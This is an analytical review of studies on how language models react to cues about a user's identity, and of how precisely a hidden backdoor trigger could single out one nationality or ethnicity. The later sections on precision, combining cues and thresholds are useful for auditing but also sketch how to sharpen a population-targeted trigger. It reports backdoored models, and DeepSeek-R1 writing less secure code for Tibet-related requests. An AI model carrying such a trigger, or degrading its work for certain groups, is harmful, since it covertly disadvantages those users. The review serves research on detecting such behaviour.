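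A group could also fare differently with different models. The two models' biases across groups tended to run in opposite directions on legal questions (correlation −0.52) but in the same direction on medical questions (0.68).

The researchers adjusted for whether participants chose their own subject or were asked to discuss their values or something controversial. They usually adjusted for other demographic attributes too, but not for each conversation's actual topic. This is a serious gap, because Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that topic predicted a model's advice much better than identity did. Some participants may also have stated their identity outright. The study therefore shows that models give slightly different advice in conversations with different groups, but not that the models inferred who the users were.

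Yan and colleagues controlled the topic more tightly by using matched conversations, but GPT-4o wrote them, so they may be less natural than real ones.

### Construct validity

Researchers often choose one kind of cue, such as a list of names, and treat the results as evidence of how a model responds to a whole group. This inference is justified only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. If names and dialect both measure how a model responds to Black users, they should change its answers in similar ways, and cues that a user is white should change them differently.

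*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's identity, using ten groups defined by gender, race or age. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement of identity, each placed in either the user's message or the system prompt. The other two were an earlier conversation with a real person and one written by a language model.

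The researchers collected 10.5 million responses from seven models, including GPT-4o mini and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models answered 500 of Kearney and colleagues' questions, checked medical claims, wrote about political issues, and judged disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

Gemma 3 27B's answer to one health question depended on the type of gender cue it received. Given no information about the user, it answered "yes". When users stated their gender in the message, it answered "no" to women, men and non-binary people. When the cue was a name, it answered "yes" only for the man's name. When the cue was an earlier conversation, it answered "yes" for everyone.

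Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and demographic attribute, counting each of the five subjects in Kearney and colleagues' questions as a separate task. They found significant differences between groups in 20 of the 24 when users stated their identity in the message, but in only one when the system prompt gave a name. Each name was closely tied to one group. For example, at least 90% of North Carolina voters with each name used to signal race belonged to the intended racial group.

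Real conversations produced significant differences in nine combinations. In only two of those nine did another cue produce exactly the same differences.

#### One group, three conclusions

The table compares results for three cues, averaged over all seven models. Positive numbers mean a higher result for the first group named, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| | Stated in the user's message | Name in the user's message | Earlier real conversation |
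|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to seek medical care, Black minus white users (percentage points) | +8.9* | −0.1 | +1.3* |
| Accuracy in judging disputes, Black minus white users (percentage points) | −4.0* | +0.1 | +1.2* |
| Recommended salary, users aged 55 and over minus those aged 35–54 | +$2,155* | −$4 | −$666* |

Whether these models judge disputes equally well for Black and white users depends on how an auditor signals the user's race. Accuracy here means agreement with the Reddit community's verdict. In tests of the same models on the same disputes, the models are less accurate for Black users when the auditor states the user's race, show no difference when the auditor uses names, and are more accurate for Black users when the auditor uses earlier conversations.

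Salary recommendations also reverse, rising when a user states an older age but falling when the model sees an older person's conversation instead. The stated age may lead the model to infer more work experience, while the conversation might suggest something else, such as retirement. Kearney and colleagues also found that older people's conversations led to lower salary recommendations, but they used conversations from the same collection, so their finding is not independent support.

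The figures for real conversations are the least reliable. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not match their topics. Their significance tests treated every response as a separate observation, although thousands of responses followed the same five conversations. The 1.2-point gap may therefore reflect what those five people happened to discuss.

### How similar are the changes?

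Tonneau and colleagues measured how closely the effects of different cues match. They tested names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements in 14.8 million prompts asking for health, legal or salary advice. For each question, they calculated how far a cue moved the model's answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then correlated the shifts from one cue with those from another across thousands of questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues produced the same pattern of changes. The table gives approximate averages for race across Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

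| Shifts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, different collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, average over different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

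The kind of cue mattered more than the group it pointed to. In the last two rows, a Black name and a white name changed the answers in almost the same way, while a Black name and an African American English (AAE) version of the question changed them in less similar ways. A good measure of race should produce the opposite pattern.

This may be partly because the same kind of cue adds similar text for both groups. The prompts with names began with a line such as "[MEMORY: User name is Tyrone]", and such a line may affect a model's answers whatever the name. Explicit statements separated the two groups somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.89.

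The dialect figure is probably too low. Each question had only one AAE version but 200 versions for each list of names, so random variation in the answers would have reduced the dialect correlations more than the name correlations.

Weeber and colleagues reported much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. But they correlated the answers, not the changes in the answers, and that correlation can be high even when two cues have opposite effects. Suppose a model answers "yes" to three questions 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. A name changes these rates to 12%, 50% and 88%, and dialect changes them to 8%, 50% and 92%. The two sets of answers have a correlation of 1, because the same questions still get the most "yes" answers. But the shifts are +2, 0 and −2 points for the name and −2, 0 and +2 for dialect, so their correlation is −1.

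#### When the direction of bias changes

Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes for Black and white users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave significantly different results in opposite directions. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio of "yes" answers for Black users to those for white users ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, depending on the cue.

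If an audit used only one cue, its conclusion would differ from that of most other cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. These disagreements mostly involve small effects, since every ratio for race was between 0.92 and 1.08. A small average effect is hard to interpret if its direction depends on the cue.

The dialect results come from comparing AAE with standard English, which many Black Americans write. They therefore show how rewriting a question in dialect changes a model's answers, not how its answers differ between typical Black and white users.

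### Guessing and acting on the guess

In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo 2 never guessed that the writer of a prompt in African American English (AAE) was Black, even when asked for the writer's race. Yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the same question was written in AAE.

When models did guess a user's race, the guess often predicted the models' advice better than the race the researchers had intended to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than white, after adjusting for the intended race and reading difficulty. The corresponding effect of the intended race was $238. This analysis combined all the cues, including explicit statements of the user's race. GPT-5.2 nearly always guessed correctly from those statements, so the larger figure may partly reflect their strong effect.

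A model can also infer a lot about a user and hardly use it. In an informal forum experiment, one simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating their apartment. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed that the first earned roughly ten times as much as the second, but its salary recommendations for the two differed by only about 2%. The experiment is only an illustration, and because the experimenter asked for the income guesses after the advice, Gemini may not have made them while advising.

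### Cultural cues to caste and religion

Some models stereotype a group more when a cultural practice points to it than when the text names it. In *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), for example, Llama 3.1 8B refused to write a joke about terrorism and either Muslims or someone called Mohammed, but agreed when the request described a person who prays five times a day.

Vedula and colleagues adapted short stories from an existing test of bias. Each story describes Person A and Person B, and the model has to answer a question such as which of them is the criminal. One set of stories names the two people's groups, while the other gives cultural cues, such as "Person A prays namaz" for a Muslim or "Person A wears Janeu", the sacred thread associated with Brahmins. The ambiguous stories don't give enough information to answer the question, so the correct response is "unknown".

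The bias score simplifies to:

bias = share of stereotyped answers − share of answers that reverse the stereotype

If a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 20 reversed ones and 30 "unknown" answers, its score is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. A score of 0 means no overall tendency. The table shows average scores on the ambiguous stories for eight open-weight models.

| | Group named | Cultural cue |
|---|---|---|
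| Caste | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Religion | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Region, such as being American | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| All six attributes tested | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The models correctly answered "unknown" in 88% of cases when the story named the groups, but in only 27% when it used cultural cues. When irrelevant details such as "Person A has a blue pen" replaced the cues, the models answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the extra sentences alone do not explain the drop.

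Three closed models showed less bias in response to cultural cues. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.03 and GPT-5 mini scored zero. But GPT-5 mini's zero is an average of opposing biases. It scored 0.36 on region and −0.19 on religion, although these figures come from small samples.

Instructions to avoid stereotypes reduced the open-weight models' average score from 0.32 to 0.13. Adding five worked examples reduced it to 0.05, but the score for caste was still 0.19. A model's response to a cue can therefore depend heavily on the rest of the prompt.

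These results reverse the pattern in Weeber and colleagues' tests, where stated identities usually had the largest effects. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Developers train models to avoid stereotyping named groups, which should help when a model has to say who the criminal in a story is. But a user who states their age before asking for advice may seem to want advice suited to that age. Hofmann and colleagues found a gap between overt and covert stereotypes, which fits the explanation about training.

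The cultural cues are unusually clear because Vedula and colleagues kept only the 64, out of 140, on which student annotators largely agreed. No cue to race or British nationality passed this test, so they dropped both. Human readers may not agree on what counts as a cue for some groups. The stories also describe other people, so they do not show how a model would treat a user who mentioned praying namaz.

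### Consequences for a hidden trigger

These experiments show why a model's response to one cue is no evidence that it responds to the whole group, though none of them involved a backdoor. For example, a model might be trained to have a backdoor meant for Iranians, but the backdoor might activate only for Persian names. It could then fail to activate for an Iranian who asks about cooking for Nowruz, the Persian new year, without giving a name, or even for one who writes "I am Iranian".

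Someone who trains a backdoor on several kinds of cue might teach the model to connect them, or to respond to each separately. Testing it with new names would not show which it had learned, because different name lists already produce almost identical effects in ordinary models. The builder would have to test a kind of cue that was absent from the training examples.

An auditor looking for the backdoor has the same problem. The easiest test is to state a nationality and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but this would miss a backdoor that responds only to names or local references. An auditor who found that the backdoor responds to Persian names still wouldn't know how many Iranian users it would affect.

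## How precisely could a hidden trigger single out one population?

A hidden trigger aimed at a small population would mostly activate for other people unless it very rarely misidentified outsiders. When outsiders greatly outnumber the target group, even a small percentage of them can be more people than the whole group.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a share p of a model's users belong to the target group. The trigger activates for a share r of these members (its recall) and for a share f of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Out of N users, it reaches rpN members and f(1 − p)N outsiders. Precision is the members' share of all the people for whom it activates, and N cancels out:

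precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

If 1% of a million users belong to the group, a trigger with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate activates for 9,000 of the 10,000 members. It also activates for 5% of the 990,000 other users, or 49,500 people, so its precision is 9,000 ÷ 58,500, or about 15%. The table shows the effect of changing one of the three rates.

| Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Members reached | Outsiders affected | Precision |
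|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

A trigger's precision depends much more on its false-positive rate than on whether it finds every member of the group. For a group that makes up 1% of users, a trigger with 90% recall is right more than half the time it fires only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.9%. Most studies of attribute inference report accuracy or F1 without a false-positive rate for each group, so their main results can't be used to determine whether a model could meet that standard.

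The base rate depends on which product people use the model through. Pakistanis are a small share of a worldwide chatbot's users but nearly all the users of a chatbot run by a Pakistani bank. If the target group made up 90% of users, a trigger that activated for 90% of the group and half of everyone else would have a precision of 94%, only four percentage points more than a trigger that activated for every user.

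It also matters whether the rates describe conversations or people. Suppose a trigger activates in 10% of members' conversations and 0.1% of outsiders' conversations, and 1% of conversations come from members. About half of its activations would then be correct. But the donors in *How People Use ChatGPT* had about 160 conversations each. If errors were independent, nearly every member would set off the trigger at least once over that many conversations, but so would 15% of outsiders, and members would be only about 6% of the people affected. Real errors are correlated because a person's name and interests recur from chat to chat, so members' true share of the people affected would probably lie between 6% and 50%.

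### What measured error rates imply

In Utami and Sasano's test of scientific abstracts, a fine-tuned Qwen model identified 43 of the 50 recent papers by Chinese authors, a recall of 86%. Its precision was 87.8%, so it must have labelled about 49 papers Chinese, six of them wrongly. Those six came from 350 papers by the other seven groups, which makes the false-positive rate about 1.7%.

One paper in eight was Chinese in that test. If only one text in 100 came from the Chinese group, the same error rates would give:

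precision = 0.86 × 0.01 ÷ (0.86 × 0.01 + 0.017 × 0.99) = 34%

So a classifier that was right about seven of every eight people it flagged in the test would be wrong about roughly two of every three. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six errors. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.7%, which would put precision anywhere from 58% down to 19%.

The table shows the same calculation for Korean papers in the same test and for the Indian and Pakistani users whose full ChatGPT histories Zaman and Garimella gave to Llama 3.3 70B.

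| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% of users are members | Precision if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers | 86% | 1.7% | 34% | 85% |
| Korean papers | 98% | 16% | 6% | 40% |
| Indian chat histories | 95% | 10% | 9% | 52% |
| Pakistani chat histories | 53% | 0.2% | 70% | 96% |

The two classifiers with the highest recall would be the least precise, because they assigned many outsiders to the group. The Pakistani result looks best, but the only outsiders in that study were Indians, Brazilians and Nigerians. If the false-positive rate among a chatbot's real users were 1% instead of 0.2%, precision at a 1% base rate would fall from 70% to 35%.

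The absence of false positives in a small test is weak evidence that a classifier rarely makes them. Qwen found only 15 of the 50 recent Japanese papers but labeled none of the 350 papers from other groups as Japanese. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.9% would still have about a one-in-20 chance of making no errors on those 350 papers. If Qwen had that rate and 1% of texts came from Japanese authors, its precision would be about 26%, rather than the 100% it had in the test. To show with reasonable confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 texts from outside the target group and find no errors.

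AI editing lowers recall but need not lower precision. On recent abstracts revised by GPT-4o, Qwen had a recall of 55% for Chinese papers and a false-positive rate of about 1%. At a 1% base rate, that gives a precision of about 37%, slightly higher than before the revision. The change was larger for papers from before 2016. Recall fell from 92% to 53% and false positives fell from about nine to two or three in 350, which would raise precision from 27% to about 44% at the same base rate.

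### How much does a second cue help?

Combining cues can raise precision a great deal, and the calculation is easiest with odds. If 1% of users belong to the group, the odds that a given user is a member are 1 to 99. Each cue multiplies the odds by the ratio of how common it is among members to how common it is among outsiders:

odds after = odds before × P(cue | member) ÷ P(cue | outsider)

Suppose 90% of members and 5% of outsiders have a name typical of the group. The name multiplies the odds of membership by 18, to 18 to 99, which is the same 15% precision as before. Suppose also that 60% of members and 3% of outsiders write English with traces of the group's language. These traces multiply the odds by another 20, to 360 to 99, which raises precision to 78%. In a population of a million, a trigger that required both cues would activate for 5,400 members and 1,485 outsiders. It would miss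 4,600 members, while a trigger that used only the name would miss 1,000.

By contrast, a trigger that accepted either cue would reach 9,600 members but also activate for about 77,700 outsiders, so its precision would be 11%.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the cues are independent within each group. Among outsiders, that means people with a typical name are no more likely than anyone else to show traces of the language. But outsiders with the name often come from families or neighbouring countries that share the language too. Suppose 30% of outsiders with the name show the traces, rather than 3%. The traces then only double the odds, because 60% of members show them. The trigger still reaches 5,400 members, but it now activates for 14,850 outsiders, and its precision falls from 78% to 27%.

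Cues that come from a shared culture are especially likely to overlap. Persian names and mentions of Nowruz are common among Iranians, but also among Afghans, Tajiks and the children of Iranian emigrants. A user who shows one of these cues is therefore quite likely to show the other, whatever their nationality. A question about filing taxes in Iran would separate these groups better, but few conversations contain one.

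A model may also react to each cue separately, without adding up the evidence as the formula does.

### Is measured accuracy a ceiling?

A trigger could recognise a population more accurately than a model does zero-shot. Fine-tuning greatly improved some open-weight models' guesses from names and from scientific abstracts. Newer models may also do better than those tested so far.

The information in the text limits how precisely a classifier can single out a population. If a member and an outsider send identical messages, no classifier can tell them apart. Training can teach a model that mentioning hook turns suggests a user is from Melbourne, but this doesn't help if the user only asks about spreadsheets and gives no hint of where they are from.

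An idealised example shows how firm this limit is. Suppose 40% of members' conversations contain an unmistakable sign of the group, no outsider's conversation does, and all the other conversations look alike. A perfect classifier would flag that 40% with no false alarms. To reach 90% recall, it would also have to flag five in six of members' remaining conversations, and because it couldn't tell these from outsiders' conversations, it would flag five in six of those too. If 1% of conversations were with members, precision would fall from 100% to about 1%.

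Some models receive more than the user's messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a trigger as a condition on everything the system can access, including saved memory, retrieved documents and the settings of the surrounding software. A saved home address would reveal far more about a user than most conversations do.

Published scores can also overstate accuracy in ordinary use, because test texts often contain more information than ordinary chats. For example, Nicholls and Alperin joined short comments into long texts, and Staab and colleagues tested only authors whose attributes a careful reader could infer. Balanced test sets also inflate precision, though they don't distort recall or false-positive rates.

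A purpose-trained trigger could therefore do better than an ordinary model on the same text and still do worse in everyday use than the published scores. No study covered here measures a fine-tuned model's recall and false-positive rate for one nationality or ethnicity on ordinary, unselected chats, so it is unknown which effect would be larger.

### Trading recall for precision

Raising the threshold score at which a trigger activates removes false alarms, but it also excludes members who left only weak clues.

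Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and a random member outscores a random outsider 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.95). The table shows the results of four thresholds for a million users, 10,000 of them members.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Members reached | Outsiders affected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 7,500 | 49,500 | 13% |
| 1% | 50% | 5,000 | 9,900 | 34% |
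| 0.1% | 22% | 2,200 | 990 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 800 | 99 | 89% |

The strictest threshold makes the trigger precise, but it misses more than nine in ten members of the group. Few outsiders would set off the hidden behaviour, so the backdoor would be harder to discover by accident. Low recall may not matter if the backdoor needs to affect only a few members, but a backdoor meant to affect the whole group would fail.

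Real scores may not follow bell curves, and precision at a strict threshold depends on the few people outside the target population who score extremely high. For example, a person of Iranian descent who writes about Iran every day could pass any threshold based on names and topics. The general trade-off still holds, as GPT-4o's guesses about political party showed.

### Activation rates in published tests

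Researchers have tested backdoors triggered by conditions ranging from single words to a speaker's voice. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used combinations of topic words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the language of the prompt in *BadLingual*. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to single out users who were angry and had violent intentions in *GREAT*. The most personal condition was one person's natural voice, which Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) tested as a trigger for speech-recognition models in *You Are the Trigger*.

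| Condition | Activation when the condition holds | Activation when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three topic words | over 96% | under 0.3% |
| Prompt in German, French or Italian | over 90% in most tests | usually 0%, but 40.5% in one test |
| Anger and violent intent | up to 86% | 13–28% |
| One person's voice, two models | 90.2% and 97.0% | 1.7% and 0% |

Topic words gave the cleanest separation, which is unsurprising because a model can find them directly in the text. In addition, the false-activation rate was measured on general-purpose queries, most of which are unrelated to the topic.

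A prompt's language is just as visible, but the backdoors worked less well outside the tasks used to train them. Across six tasks, a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B activated for an average of 56% of German prompts and 23% of Italian ones. Language is also a loose guide to nationality, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to target a particular group of speakers precisely. For example, a trigger based on German would miss Germans who write to a chatbot in English.

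Anger and violent intent are closer to an inferred identity, because people can express them without using any particular word. The backdoor generalised to new angry messages but separated them poorly from normal ones. At a 1% base rate, its 86% activation rate and 28% false-positive rate would give a precision of 3%. That may be too pessimistic, because Dutta and colleagues counted every harmful answer to a normal message as a false positive, including any that the model would have given without a backdoor. They mention demographic groups as a possible extension but did not test any.

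In the voice experiment, the false-positive rate depended heavily on who the non-target speakers were. For one of the other models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the rate was 3.8% among other speakers in the collection that supplied the target's recordings, and 0%, 0.2% and 19% on three standard speech collections. If one target were among a million users of a speech service, a false-positive rate of 1.7% would mean about 17,000 activations for other people. These results are little evidence about text, because a voice identifies a person far better than a few typed sentences do.

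#### Dialect as a condition

No published test appears to have used a nationality or ethnicity that a model had to infer from indirect cues as the trigger condition, then checked the result against real people's identities. The closest is *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025). It used African American English (AAE) as the condition, with standard American English for comparison, and measured the toxicity of the models' answers with an automatic classifier.

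In one set of tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an average toxicity score of 35.07 for prompts in African American English and 4.47 for prompts in standard English. A 1-billion-parameter version scored 23.84 and 11.5. The smaller model had scored 0.30 for standard English before the training, so the training also made it more toxic in response to prompts that were not meant to trigger the behaviour.

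The results were also erratic. In another set of tests, the smaller model scored 66.1 for AAE and 7.40 for standard English, while the larger one scored 2.43 and 1.82. The larger model scored 5.30 for AAE without any hidden behaviour, so the training appears to have made its answers less toxic in that test.

These scores are averages, not activation rates, so recall, false-positive rate and precision cannot be calculated from them. An average of 35 could mean that about a third of answers were extremely toxic or that most were mildly toxic. In addition, a language model wrote the AAE prompts used in training. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden behaviour can depend on dialect, but not how many Black users or how many other people it would affect.

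#### Affiliations that users state

Other tests come closer to identity by using what people say about themselves as the trigger. AuditBench is a collection of models trained to have hidden behaviours, for testing auditing methods. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes one that gives only positive feedback to users who claim to do AI safety research at Anthropic, but normal, balanced feedback to users who seem to work elsewhere, such as at OpenAI or DeepMind.

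Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models before using them in their experiments. Seven passed, including the one that responds to Anthropic researchers. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out. This threshold doesn't establish the model's exact recall or its false-positive rate for people who work elsewhere.

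Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to favour redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. They then compared its activations with those of a reference model trained to match it on ordinary prompts. By one measure, the gap for prompts that met both conditions was 4.8 standard deviations above the ordinary level, against 3.0 for prompts that nearly met them. For another test backdoor, which responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the figures were 40.4 and 3.0. The activations apparently distinguished government employees less sharply than Harry Potter fans, though these figures do not measure how often either backdoor activated.

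Recognising a stated identity is usually easy. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users who stated their race, while OLMo 2 identified only 65.1%. But if only 5% of government employees mentioned their job in a conversation, a trigger that recognised every mention could be very precise and still have a recall of 5%.

Many other test backdoors depend on the subject of a request. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that respond to topics or specific tokens. A topic is a poor guide to affiliation, because someone who asks about a politician may be a supporter, an opponent or a student writing an essay. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists organisational, linguistic, geographic and political context among "demonstrated and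 plausible" triggers. Because the list includes triggers that are only plausible, it is not evidence that anyone has built an accurate trigger for a nationality.

### Reactions that nobody is known to have planted

Released models can treat groups differently without a deliberate backdoor. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) cites a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed all ten questions in Traditional Chinese characters, which Taiwan uses, but only one in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses. Script is an unusually clear cue, but it does not identify nationality, since people in Hong Kong also use Traditional characters and people in Singapore use Simplified ones. The test is also small, and the result does not show that anyone trained the model to respond to the script itself.

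The best-known example is a test of code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security company CrowdStrike added details about the customer to the system prompt. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without these details, and in 27.2% when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

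The model was responding to the customer's location, which was stated in the prompt. It was not inferring the programmer's nationality or ethnicity, about which the prompt contained no information. The effect also wasn't selective, because the model wrote vulnerable code for other requests too. If 1% of coding requests mentioned a control system in Tibet, only 1.4% of the vulnerable answers would go to those requests.

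CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details on 50 coding tasks, five times each, for 250 answers per combination. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, and the answers were independent, a gap as large as the 8.2 points for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four gaps of that size in either direction, so the Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. That finding would be stronger evidence if it combines many contexts, but the company does not give the rates.

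Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, considered the result concerning but suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad case. CrowdStrike gave a figure for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet, and Uren assumed that those were not as bad. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. It was right on 91% of 85 answers that a person had scored, so its errors could have affected the comparison.

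CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these groups' names with something negative, and that this association then affected its code. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that CrowdStrike also found nearly twice as many flaws as usual in code for a system that supposedly belonged to the Islamic State militant group, which is not sensitive mainly in China. A general tendency to do worse work for groups the model associates with something bad would explain both results without a planted trigger, though CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.
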